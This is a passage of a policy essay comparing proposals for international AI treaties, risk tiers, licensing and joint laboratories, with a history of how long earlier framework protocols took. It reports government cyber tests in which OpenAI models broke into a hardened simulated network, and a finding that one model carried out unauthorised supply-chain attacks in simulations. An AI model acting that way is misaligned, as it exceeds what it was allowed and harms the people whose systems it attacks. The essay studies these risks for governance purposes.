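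CIGI's rule depends on which estimates count as reasonable. If the commission accepts Team E's work, the most conservative estimate points to a ban. If it rejects that work as unsound, Team D's estimate becomes the highest and the system goes to the joint laboratory. The scientists who judge Team E's estimate would therefore decide whether anyone may build the system, although the outline reserves political decisions for the council. The council would still have some freedom, since conservative estimates need only "inform" its decision, and it could choose licensing even after reading all five reports.

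The rule would also affect how companies and governments behave. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk can tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. Under CIGI's rule, another low estimate would change nothing, so the developer would do better to attack Team E. It might do this through useful research, such as a test showing that the system lacks an ability Team E had assumed, or through a campaign against Team E's scientists. A government would also have a reason to sponsor high estimates of the risk from its rivals' systems.

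Even a well-run assessment could miss the total risk, because the tiers apply to one system or type of system at a time. If companies ran fifty licensed systems, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe per year, the combined annual chance would be about 1 in 2,000, five times the level at which the council in this example would ban a single system.

### GPT-6.2 Astra under the protocol

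A real system would be harder to place than the invented one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, is a useful test case because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined it just before release.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had strong defences, and its designers had not planted a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April 2026, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network.

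*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 in computing. The institute said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", a cyber capability threshold that the company set itself.

Under the Safety Protocol, the commission would first have had to judge GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI trained it. The commission could then have used only indirect evidence, such as the planned computing power and the record of earlier models. It could have assessed the finished model much better, but by then the development the protocol is supposed to control would already have happened.

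The commission would next have to turn AISI's findings into an estimate of global risk. AISI measured whether the models could attack one kind of network in favourable conditions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main limits of the test: no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, the network was small and unlike those of most real organisations, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test may also have understated what the models could do, since larger budgets or a human expert might have improved their results.

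A second tester, Irregular, also found a sharp increase in ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 per cent on hard security challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. An assessor who relied on this result might place GPT-6 Astra in a lower tier than one who had seen only AISI's result.

The protocol covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This evidence is relevant, but nobody knows how to convert it into a yearly probability of catastrophe. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, drawing on the researcher Luca Righetti, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect,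 but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

This evidence makes it hard to call the risk negligible. A licence seems the natural outcome, because CIGI's suggested conditions, outside testing and strong protection for the weights, address the dangers AISI found. A cautious commission could still argue for the joint laboratory on the grounds that some reasonable experts would put the risk of a global disaster above the council's limit. Without that limit, nobody can say which of the two would be chosen.

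The outline also doesn't specify whether the commission should assess a model with its safeguards on or off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that its results do not reflect how the models behave in public use, because AISI switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse for the tests. With its safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra might belong in the licensing tier. But a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so a prudent assessor might ignore them.

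If the commission put GPT-6.2 Astra in the joint-laboratory tier, its decision would come too late to prevent a public release. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it soon afterwards, and AISI published its results on 1 December. The tiers are meant to cover existing systems as well as proposed ones, but the protocol has no procedure for a product already in use. OpenAI might have to withdraw the model and hand its weights to the laboratory, and customers might have to stop using it at once or within a year. Someone would also have to decide whether to compensate the company.

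### What negotiators would have to fill in

The most important gap is the boundaries between the tiers, which the outline leaves to the council. The outline does not specify who would sit on the council or how its members would vote, though one of the protocol's principles requires decisions on global risks to come from a "legitimate and globally representative process". The conference of the parties has the same gap, but the council's voting rule would decide whether other states could ban a system over the objections of the country that built it. Majority voting and a veto for the leading AI powers could both be called representative, and a government would want to know which it was getting before it joined.

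Negotiators would also have to settle whether a decision binds a state that voted against it. The council would handle amendments to the protocol, so a majority could conceivably add duties that a party had never accepted. Many governments would need their parliaments' approval to take on such duties.

On inspections, Cass-Beggs and colleagues specify only that the agency should monitor both states and firms. It could use visits to data centres, reports from chip manufacturers, devices that record how chips are used, or a mix of these. Each method reveals different confidential information. An inspector might learn enough from a company's training code to help a competitor, but would learn little about the system's risk from electricity use alone. Governments would resist the more intrusive methods most strongly at military sites, where violations might also be easiest to hide.

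The only penalty the paper mentions is sanctions. It does not specify whether these would be trade restrictions, fines, loss of access to the joint laboratory or something else. Nor does it set out how penalties would differ between minor breaches, such as a government filing a late report, and serious ones, such as secretly building a prohibited system.

The protocol also lacks a budget. The agency and commission would need expert staff, but the joint laboratory would cost much more because it would have to train more advanced systems than private companies were allowed to build. States that paid most of the cost would probably expect to control the research and share in the profits. Poorer states could reply that everyone bears the risk and that the laboratory is supposed to serve shared global goals. Negotiators would also need a rule for members that leave after their scientists have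 learned how the laboratory's systems work.

### Two possible futures

Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate the protocol with two deliberately simple scenarios. In one, AI improves more slowly than expected while researchers find good ways to control it. Few systems could cause a global disaster, so national governments regulate most AI systems. International rules cover basic matters, such as preventing the theft of powerful models and the open release of models that could cause widespread harm. The joint laboratory has little to do, and no system is too dangerous to build.

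In the other scenario, AI progresses rapidly but no one finds reliable ways to control it. Licensing then has to stop everyone inside the system from building dangerous models, and keep computing power and other essential resources away from everyone outside it. Many of the most advanced systems move to the joint laboratory. Even the laboratory refrains from training the most powerful models it could, in case they escape human control.

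The same bodies and tiers would serve in both futures, and only the number of systems in each tier would change. This is an advantage because governments would not have to negotiate a new treaty each time the technology developed unexpectedly. But states would have to pay for institutions that might never be needed, or might be needed before they were ready.

Events in 2026 look closer to the faster scenario. AISI described a rapid advance in cyber capability between April and December, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority.

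The 2024 paper pairs slow progress with good control and fast progress with poor control, which leaves out some awkward combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota later treated the speed of progress, the reliability of control and the number of leading developers as separate questions. Two of their five scenarios involve a superintelligence that obeys its owner, who might be a single country or one of several rivals. It is unclear where the Safety Protocol would place such a system. The owner would be unlikely to lose control of it, but could use it to dominate everyone else. The council might treat that as misuse, but a government that owned the system would argue that the subject belonged under the separate protocol on concentrations of power, which it would not have to join.

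### Who would the protocol bind?

A core group of states could adopt the Safety Protocol without waiting for the convention's other members. This would save time but leave the other governments free to do what the protocol forbids.

If twelve states bring the protocol into force and a thirteenth, home to a leading AI company, joins only the convention, that company could still train a system that the commission would have prohibited. The thirteenth state could attend the conference of the parties and endorse safe AI, but the agency would have no right to inspect the company's data centres, and the government would have broken none of the protocol's three duties. The twelve members, whose own companies have held back, would face the same danger as before and lose ground to a competitor. If one of their companies had been refused a licence, it might try to move its work to the thirteenth state.

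As the faster scenario suggests, members could put pressure on outsiders by no longer selling them advanced chips or renting them computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that a few suppliers dominate production of these chips, which makes it possible to exclude buyers. The core group's strength would therefore depend less on how many states joined than on whether they included the ones that make the chips. Without those states, a group of middle powers could regulate its own companies but would have little influence over companies elsewhere.

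Restricting chips would not recall models that people had already downloaded. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. In 2025 these open-weight models were six to ten months behind the most advanced models in cyber ability. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, though it cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps in the most advanced models' ability. If they did, a licensing system that did not cover their developers might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months.

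Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that the protocol "should eventually apply universally", so that no country can impose unacceptable risks on the rest of humanity. They set no deadline for universal membership and offer no incentive to join, and they list the lack of incentives as an unsolved problem. Until membership is universal, a small group would make decisions that affect everyone, contrary to the protocol's own principle of global representation. Non-members could perhaps speak in the council without a vote, but the outline does not provide for this.

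### The problems its authors acknowledge

Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that political polarisation could weaken domestic support for international agreements, and that tension between countries could make AI development more secretive and more tolerant of risk. They also admit that they have no ready way to persuade states to accept limits on technologies those states want to invest in, or to verify and enforce the limits.

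The CIGI paper also lists technical gaps. Enforcement might require detecting how people use computing power around the world, and much of the technology for this needs further research. Methods of securing information about advanced models and tests that reliably find dangerous abilities need more research too. The tests have improved since 2024, but the models have as well. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months building the network that OpenAI's models defeated, and that its chief executive had expected it to last much longer. Once a model succeeds in every run, the same test cannot measure how much more capable its successor is.

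The most difficult questions on their list concern proof of safety: how much assurance a developer should have to provide before continuing with a potentially catastrophic technology, who should measure it, and whether such assurance is possible for something without precedent. If it isn't, the rule on conservative estimates could indefinitely ban the most capable systems or confine them to the joint laboratory. The governments with the most advanced AI companies would be the least likely to join on those terms.

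## What do other proposals fix at the start?

CIGI would have states agree on a light founding treaty and put nearly all the rules in protocols. An expert panel reporting to former presidents of the UN General Assembly instead wants the founding convention to define tiers of risk and limits on development. The Munich Convention includes bans on certain uses of AI in its first text. A report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, recommends building a UN platform first and adding treaties gradually.

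### Risk tiers in the founding convention

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly can advise the UN but has no power over it. At its 2024 meeting in Seoul, the council called for a panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it thought earlier international work had dealt mainly with narrower systems. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel had nine members. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, chaired it. The other members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, and José Jaime Villalobos, who, with Maas, had already made the case for a framework convention.

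The panel presented its report in Bratislava in April 2025 and published it in May. All nine members thought companies might well build AGI within the decade, while national and international rules would take years to create. They therefore wanted the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four proposals: an observatory to track research and warn governments, a certification system, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

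The panel describes the convention in only one paragraph, but the convention would contain more than CIGI's founding treaty. In the English text reproduced by dw2 (2025) in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, the panel wants the convention to "define clear risk tiers". The international response would become stricter with each tier, from common standards and licences to joint research facilities for riskier systems. The panel also wants "red lines or tripwires" on development.

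The panel's tiers closely resemble CIGI's, and the panel cites CIGI's paper in a footnote to its paragraph on them, which also appears in the Dutch edition, The Millennium Project's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*. But CIGI puts its tiers in the Safety Protocol, which a party to the convention can decline to join. The panel's wording, read literally, would require every party to accept the tiers.

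The panel may not have intended this, since the same paragraph calls for "flexible protocols" to manage risk. If the convention only required stricter controls for riskier systems, governments could agree on it fairly quickly, but the first conference of the parties would still have to decide where each tier begins. If the convention set the boundaries itself, negotiators would have to settle the hardest question in CIGI's Safety Protocol before any treaty existed. That could easily take longer than the panel thinks governments have.

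A red line would be easier to include in a founding treaty, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of risk. States might agree, for example, that nobody may build a system that copies itself onto other computers without permission. A tripwire is an ability that triggers a response. Once tests show that a model has it, the developer must add safeguards or stop. The panel cites earlier work on both ideas, including an article on red lines that Russell co-wrote, but does not say which red lines or tripwires it wants.

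The convention's scope is another difficulty. The panel's mandate says there is no universally accepted definition of AGI. It describes AGI as a general-purpose system that can learn, edit its own code and solve new problems autonomously roughly as well as people or better. It also says that no such system exists yet.

A year later, slides for the same council defined AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026) divided it into early, middle and late stages, and the ability to rewrite its own code now marked the middle stage. Glenn noted that some people think AGI has already arrived under one definition of the early stage, which covers systems that match people across diverse cognitive tasks. A company could therefore argue under the older definition that its newest model fell outside the treaty, while a regulator using the newer one could argue that the treaty already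 applied. If negotiators left the choice of definition to the conference, governments would join without knowing which of their companies the convention covered.

### An observatory, a certificate and a study

The panel's other three recommendations could go ahead without the convention. The General Assembly can create bodies by resolution, as it did with its scientific panel on AI, so an observatory could start work before any government had ratified a treaty. However, no company or government would have to show the observatory what it was building, so its early warnings would depend on public information and voluntary reports unless a treaty later gave it access to more.

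The panel's plan for certification is the hardest to assess. The published report's section on it only repeats an earlier paragraph about the urgency of the subject. The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025) later explained that certifiers would verify that an AGI system is aligned with human values, stays under control, does not deceive people and comes from a secure development process. But the panel also warns in its report that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing existential risks from AGI with high confidence, and until they do, it is difficult to see what a certifier could honestly certify.

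The panel recommends only a feasibility study for the agency, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an imperfect model. The IAEA has its own founding treaty, so copying it might require a second treaty alongside the convention. The panel does not explain how the two would fit together. The convention could conceivably enter into force with a licensing tier while governments were still studying whether to create an agency to supervise the licences. CIGI avoids this problem by putting its licensing rules and its agency in the same protocol.

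By May 2026 the plan had not advanced far. Glenn still listed the special session as something for member states to request. He suggested that a "Committee of the Willing" carry out the feasibility study and that a committee of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which brings together national parliaments, draft a model law on AGI licences. He also relayed a message from Bengio that the UN's scientific panel, whose expertise the observatory was supposed to use, had no working group on AGI.

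### What the Millennium Project's survey found

The council asked Glenn to form the panel because of a study by his organisation. In the first phase, 55 AGI experts answered 22 questions about the main issues. In the second, a wider group that included futurists, diplomats and lawyers rated possible rules for non-military AGI. They used a Real-Time Delphi, a survey in which participants can read one another's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline. The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023.

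The Millennium Project's summary, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 rules and five models of governance. In the full report, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), only about 230 of the 338 people who signed in answered any question, and between 179 and 190 rated each model. The full report contains 41 rules, in six lists, and gives the share of participants who rated each rule 9 or 10.

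| Possible rule | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI | 74% |
| The UN agency can address and deter dangerous AGI arms races | 66% |
| Developers must prove safety before they get a licence | 57% |
| AGI systems must comply with a possible UN convention | 57% |
| Authorised outsiders carry out unscheduled inspections | 47% |
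| The UN agency has random access to AGI code | 40% |
| The UN agency can intercept the chips or electricity of serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| The UN agency learns from the verification systems of weapons treaties | 28% |

Participants were most enthusiastic about rules for how a machine should behave, and noticeably less so about the inspections, access to code and control of supplies that an international agency might need to check compliance. This is some evidence for CIGI's view that states could agree on objectives before they agree on enforcement, although the participants were not governments. The figures count only the top two scores, so a low percentage doesn't mean that everyone else opposed the rule.

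Some of the high scores deserve little weight. Sixty per cent gave 9 or 10 to making AGI respect Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. As one participant objected, these laws are a plot device, and Asimov repeatedly showed that they were inadequate.

The rules are written for an arrangement in which governments license AGI systems and a UN agency certifies their licensing procedures. National regulators would therefore still decide whether to license each system, as they could under CIGI's licensing tier. But the survey considered only nonmilitary AGI, and one participant asked how a civilian agency could stop AGI from spreading through military agencies. CIGI's duty to prevent unacceptably dangerous systems has no exemption for military systems.

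None of the five governance models won clear support. The most popular was a body of governments, companies and other groups that would use narrow AI systems to help it monitor AGI; 51 per cent of raters expected this model to be highly or very highly effective. A UN AGI agency that shared its work with existing UN and trade bodies got 47 per cent. Letting AGI emerge from many developers, with no owner, is almost the opposite idea, and it got 45 per cent. A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI came last, at 41 per cent. There were so few raters that gaps of a few percentage points mean little.

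The model closest to CIGI's joint laboratory divided participants most. It would concentrate the most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised computing centres and give all parties to a treaty equal access to them. While 42 per cent rated it highly, 36 per cent expected its effectiveness to be low or very low, the largest such share for any model. Critics argued that it would remove the profits that drive AI development, and that countries outside the treaty could still build unregulated systems.

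Cass-Beggs and colleagues left the lack of incentives to join unsolved. One participant suggested addressing this by offering early access to the most advanced chips and research to those who voluntarily accept monitoring. A government might find this offer easier to defend at home than the threat to withhold chips from outsiders. It would work only if the countries that make the chips were willing to share them.

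The survey had no question about whether states should start with a general convention and add protocols later. Participants rated compliance with a possible UN convention but were not asked what it should contain. Their answers therefore cannot show whether the panel was right to recommend a framework convention, or whether the risk tiers belong in it.

### Treaties built around prohibitions

A founding treaty could also start by banning something. Villalobos, who sat on Glenn's panel, now leads work on multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns against the race to build uncontrollable AI. Its profile of him, *José Jaime Villalobos*, describes his main task as building a new international governance regime for AI. In May 2026 Glenn told the former Assembly presidents that Villalobos was leading work on a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI.

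The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not appear to have published that draft. On its *Policy and Research* page, FLI calls for an international framework to spread the benefits of AI and reduce its global risks. These aims match two of CIGI's three sub-objectives. The page also lists a December 2025 paper on sharing the benefits of AI, with Villalobos among its authors, but no treaty text.

Villalobos's earlier work leaves open what kind of treaty it will be. With Maas, he favoured a hybrid convention. But in 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended a $15,000 grant for him to study a ban on misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AGI whose goals conflict with what people intend. FLI described the project in *International Treaty on the Prohibition of Misaligned Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). Villalobos planned to compare existing legal limits on dangerous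 technologies and activities, from nuclear weapons to greenhouse gas emissions above a cap, then identify where current law fails to address AGI and recommend how a treaty could do better.

Such a treaty would impose a strict duty from the first day, but its effect would depend on who decides whether a system is misaligned. One participant in the Millennium Project's survey doubted that anyone could say what proof of alignment would look like, since we have no way to establish alignment between people. Unless the treaty specified a test or named an independent judge, each government could declare its own companies' systems aligned. A red line on a specific ability would cover less but be harder to evade.

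FLI's public demands are more concrete. In September 2026, while world leaders were discussing AI at the General Assembly, FLI's head, Anthony Aguirre, called on every country to adopt four measures immediately (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Companies would have to guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable before getting a licence to develop or release them. They would be liable for harm, and their executives could face criminal charges for significant harm. Governments would halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They would also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

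These are demands for national laws, so a government could act on them without waiting for a treaty. If they were a convention's founding duties, they would go far beyond the CIGI convention and overlap heavily with the Safety Protocol. They would not provide a scientific commission to estimate the risks or a joint laboratory to take over the riskiest work. Each country would have to judge for itself whether a company's guarantee was good enough, and two regulators could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

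A treaty to halt recursive self-improvement would also have to specify how much AI developers can use AI in their research. Glenn's panel observed that companies increasingly use their most powerful models to speed up this research. Banning all such use would stop ordinary programming work at every major developer, but a ban only on systems that improve themselves without any human involvement might stop very little.

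Market exclusion is useful for countries that have no leading AI companies. They cannot stop a training run abroad, but they can ban sales of the resulting product at home. If a large market such as the European Union did this, a company might change its plans. A small country would have less influence, and its businesses would lose access to tools their competitors use. Exclusion would also do little about open-weight models.

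The Munich Convention bans certain uses of AI to protect human rights. A state that joined would therefore have to stop or prevent specific uses, which the CIGI convention would not require.

Banning a use of AI is easier than banning a level of risk. Lawyers can describe what a police force or an employer may not do with AI, and a court can examine whether it happened, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But a ban on uses does not, by itself, limit what companies build. If a dangerous model escaped its developer's control during testing, for example, it could cause harm before anyone had used it for a prohibited purpose. The Munich text and the Safety Protocol address largely different problems, so a state could sensibly want both.

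### Institutions before treaties

The World Internet Conference's proposal, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), reverses the usual order: the General Assembly would first authorise a global platform for AI safety, and states' obligations would be set out only later. Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge. The contributors came from several countries and from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, but the writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the conference.

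The proposal for a new platform starts from the view that the UN already does a good deal of work on AI, but spreads it across too many bodies. UNESCO, its educational and scientific agency, promotes ethical standards, the International Telecommunication Union works on technical standards, and the Human Rights Council deals with privacy. The platform would draw on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and coordinate these efforts. It would also set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". Obligations for member states would follow gradually, through instruments such as international conventions.

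With this order, the General Assembly could set up the platform by majority vote, and no single government could delay it by refusing to ratify a treaty. All UN members, including the United States and China, could take part from the beginning. But an Assembly resolution cannot normally oblige a state to admit inspectors or prevent a company from training a model. Until the first convention entered into force, the platform would have oversight authority only over governments that cooperated.

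The report ends with a table of 25 proposed mechanisms, most paired with precedents from other international bodies. Under the boldest, countries would agree on procedures for rapid joint action in emergencies, which could include suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of a model and freezing financial flows. CIGI's outline has no mechanism this fast, since sanctions would have to wait for a council decision.

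Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the emergency committee under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations as the precedent for the emergency mechanism, but the committee is much weaker. It advises the organisation's director-general, who can issue recommendations that governments are free to ignore. A body modelled on it could declare an AI emergency but could not order anyone to switch off a data centre.

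A similar problem affects their proposal for an internationally recognised system of risk categories, which is modelled on the IAEA's International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. That scale rates the severity of accidents and other events. It helps governments explain to the public what has happened, but does not determine who may build a reactor. CIGI's tiers would have to classify systems before anyone trained them, which requires predicting their risk. An AI event scale would be easier to create and might provide evidence for such predictions, but only after some incidents had occurred.

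Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's proposal is more generous to poorer countries than CIGI's proposed founding treaty, which leaves benefit-sharing to later protocols. They suggest AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, along with long-term training and controlled sharing of computing power, algorithms and data. Countries' duties would vary with their level of development and technological capacity, an idea borrowed from the UN climate convention.

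The report relies heavily on reviews and reputation for enforcement. The platform would regularly assess each country's compliance and ensure that violations damaged its international standing. This could influence a government that wants a voice in writing the rules, but it would be less effective against one that thought advanced AI could give it a decisive military or economic advantage.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also object to export controls and "technological blockades", which they accuse some countries of using to gain a strategic advantage. A core group under the Safety Protocol might have to use such controls to withhold advanced chips from countries that refused to join. Governments that share the objection would probably see the protocol as an attempt to protect its founders' technological lead. CIGI's plan would therefore face resistance over enforcement even from people who accept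 its account of the risks.

New York University's Center on International Cooperation proposes something even lighter. Its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) advises on how to run the UN's new series of intergovernmental meetings on AI. The centre suggests that the meetings could aim to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, organised in pillars, with annexes as the concrete products. It thinks the credibility of the process depends on getting the first meeting right.

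A roadmap is a plan, so its annexes would not bind governments unless states separately turned them into law. Annexes to a treaty, by contrast, usually have the same legal force as the treaty and can contain its most important rules, such as a list of banned chemicals. Governments could still agree on common safety tests in a roadmap's annex, which companies could start using and negotiators could later copy into a protocol.

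### How the proposals compare

The table compares what each proposal would put in place first. CIGI's convention appears in the last row without any of its protocols. For FLI, the table uses Aguirre's public demands.

| Proposal | Scope | First institution to act | Founding duties | Deferred matters | Legal force if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert panel | AGI | General Assembly, in a special session | Possibly risk tiers, with licensing and red lines | Tier boundaries, protocols and a possible agency | The convention would bind its parties |
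| FLI | Unsafe or uncontrollable AI | National governments | Licensing, liability, a halt to some research, and market exclusion | Any international text | Binding only as national law |
| Munich Convention | AI, data and human rights | UN Human Rights Council, if it takes up the text | Bans on certain uses | Negotiation by states | Would bind its parties |
| World Internet Conference report | AI safety and fair development | UN platform created by the General Assembly | None | States' obligations, set by later conventions | None before the first convention |
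| NYU roadmap | Global AI governance | UN Global Dialogue | None | Any binding rules | None |
| CIGI convention | AI's benefits, risks and major decisions | Conference of the parties | Mostly procedural | Nearly all rules for AI systems | Would bind its parties |

The proposals differ in large part because the groups worry about different harms. The Munich drafters are concerned with what governments and companies do to people with AI, and much of that conduct is familiar enough to prohibit by name. Glenn's panel and CIGI are trying to regulate systems that may not exist yet, so they propose tiers and procedures whose details can be filled in later. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh are almost as concerned with unequal access as with danger, and a platform that distributes money and training can start before anyone agrees on a ban.

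The groups also need agreement from different people. FLI is campaigning and can ask for everything at once, since it doesn't have to negotiate a text that the United States, China and a hundred other delegations would accept. The World Internet Conference paper calls for a system that every UN member could enter as an equal, which favours a body with broad membership and few initial duties. NYU's centre is advising an existing series of meetings, so it has to propose something they could produce.

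The proposals have more in common than their different sponsors suggest, partly because some of the same people worked on them. Glenn's UN panel cites CIGI's paper for its convention. Villalobos served on that panel, co-wrote the earlier paper on which two of CIGI's authors commented, and leads FLI's treaty work. Jaan Tallinn, another panel member, is one of FLI's founders. Both CIGI and the UN panel recommend licences for some systems and joint facilities for riskier ones, but this is largely one idea shared within a small network, so their agreement is little evidence of whether governments would accept it.

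## Does leaving the detail until later work?

Past framework conventions are better evidence than agreement among a few experts, and their record is mixed. States agreed to limit named chemicals two and a half years after adopting the ozone convention. Under the climate convention, they took more than five years to agree on the Kyoto Protocol and another seven to bring it into force. AI negotiators would have few of the advantages that made the ozone talks quick.

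### The arguments for waiting, and the replies

Villalobos and Maas hope a framework convention could bring rival blocs into one regime, and they cite as a precedent the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states negotiated during the Cold War. The precedent fits AI imperfectly because that convention came with three protocols, so governments could read much of the detail before they joined. The CIGI convention has no finished protocol for them to read.

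A shared treaty may also fail to keep the blocs together. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who warns that states may ratify different protocols, each with its own reservations (statements exempting a state from particular terms). If one bloc joined only a protocol on AI safety and the other only one on sharing benefits, they would belong to the same convention but share almost no detailed duties.

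States would still meet regularly, and weaker states would keep their seats in the later talks. CIGI's plan weakens this protection by letting a core group start the Safety Protocol on its own. A seat is also of little use if the talks produce little. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls international bodies that lack the power to do anything useful "empty institutions". The AI conference could easily become one, because CIGI's plan leaves the bodies with real powers to the protocols.

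Villalobos and Maas reply that a weak agreement is arguably better than none if the alternative is to leave large parts of AI unregulated. That depends on what governments would otherwise do. If they would do nothing, a weak conference does little harm, but if a dozen of them would negotiate a detailed treaty on dangerous models, the conference might take up the diplomats and political attention that treaty needs. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge the risk that a framework convention could give the illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions.

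Another argument for deferral is that later rules can use better science. Villalobos and Maas, drawing on Matz-Lück, think a two-stage process could produce better-informed protocols with firmer political support. But they point out that the risks from AI may be more immediate than those from climate change, or harder to repair. In that case, the evidence might arrive too late to prevent harm. Better evidence also does not necessarily lead to better rules. Villalobos and Maas cite a 2021 review by Isak Stoddard and colleagues, which discusses how far the climate convention's lack of concrete duties explains why governments were slow to cut emissions, even as the science became more certain.

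Another drawback of vague duties is that they usually set a minimum and no maximum. An ambitious government can do more than the treaty asks, but it could have passed strict laws without a treaty. A convention adds most when it changes what reluctant governments do, and vague duties affect those governments least because they can treat the minimum as all they owe.

The last main argument for deferral is that it avoids locking in early mistakes. Noémie Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, lists provisions for protocols, amendments and annexes among the features that help environmental treaties adapt, and reports that research has linked some of these features to more frequent changes. But a detailed treaty can have an amendment clause too. The Montreal Protocol contained many specific limits, and its parties began amending it within three years. According to LegaCarta's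 *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1987), they have amended it five times, first in London in 1990 and then in Copenhagen in 1992.

Matz-Lück observes that ordinary treaty law governs both frameworks and protocols. A bad protocol is therefore about as hard to correct as a bad standalone treaty. Deferring the detail only lets governments commit themselves later, when they may know more. That is a real gain for a technology as uncertain as AI, but calling the approach "flexible" overstates it.

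Whether it is worth waiting for the detail depends largely on why the negotiators deferred it. If they lacked knowledge, a protocol should follow fairly soon after the evidence arrives. If they disagreed about who should bear the costs, as Matz-Lück suspects of many framework conventions, better evidence will not settle the argument. The ozone treaties look like an example of the first situation, and the climate treaties of the second.

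### How long the protocols took

The table shows six later treaties made under four founding conventions. It includes the 2015 Paris Agreement, which functions as a protocol although it isn't called one. All figures are in years.

| Later treaty | From founding text to agreed text | From agreed text to entry into force | Between the two entries into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
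| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 5.6 | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| Cartagena Protocol (biodiversity) | 7.7 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| Protocol on illicit trade (tobacco) | 9.5 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| Nagoya Protocol (biodiversity) | 18.4 | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 23.6 | 0.9 | 22.6 |

Villalobos and Maas use the last of these measures and round it to whole years, giving 11 for Kyoto, 22 for Paris, 10 for Cartagena and 21 for Nagoya. For ozone they give four months. The gap was in fact 101 days, because the convention entered into force on 22 September 1988 (ECOLEX, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985) and the protocol on 1 January 1989 (LegaCarta).

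Those 101 days make the ozone protocol look quicker than it was. The convention took three and a half years to enter into force because Article 17, reprinted in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), required twenty ratifications and a further ninety days. States had signed the Montreal Protocol a year before the convention bound anyone. A fairer measure is the time between the two texts, which was almost exactly thirty months. The United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1989) records that states concluded the convention on 22 March 1985 and the protocol on 16 September 1987.

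The figures for the climate treaties also cover two different kinds of delay. States had agreed on the Kyoto Protocol by 1997 (Morgenstern 2009, *One, Two or One and a Half Protocols?*), so most of the eleven years went on ratification. This was slow because the protocol could not take effect until industrialised countries with a large share of emissions had ratified it, and the United States stayed out. With Paris, most of the delay came before governments had agreed on a text, and they brought it into force less than a year later. It helped that each government chose its own emissions target, so ratifying committed it to less than Kyoto had.

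These delays would call for different remedies in an AI protocol. A low ratification threshold would prevent a repeat of Kyoto's seven-year delay, but it would not help governments agree on what the protocol should contain.

### Why the ozone talks went faster

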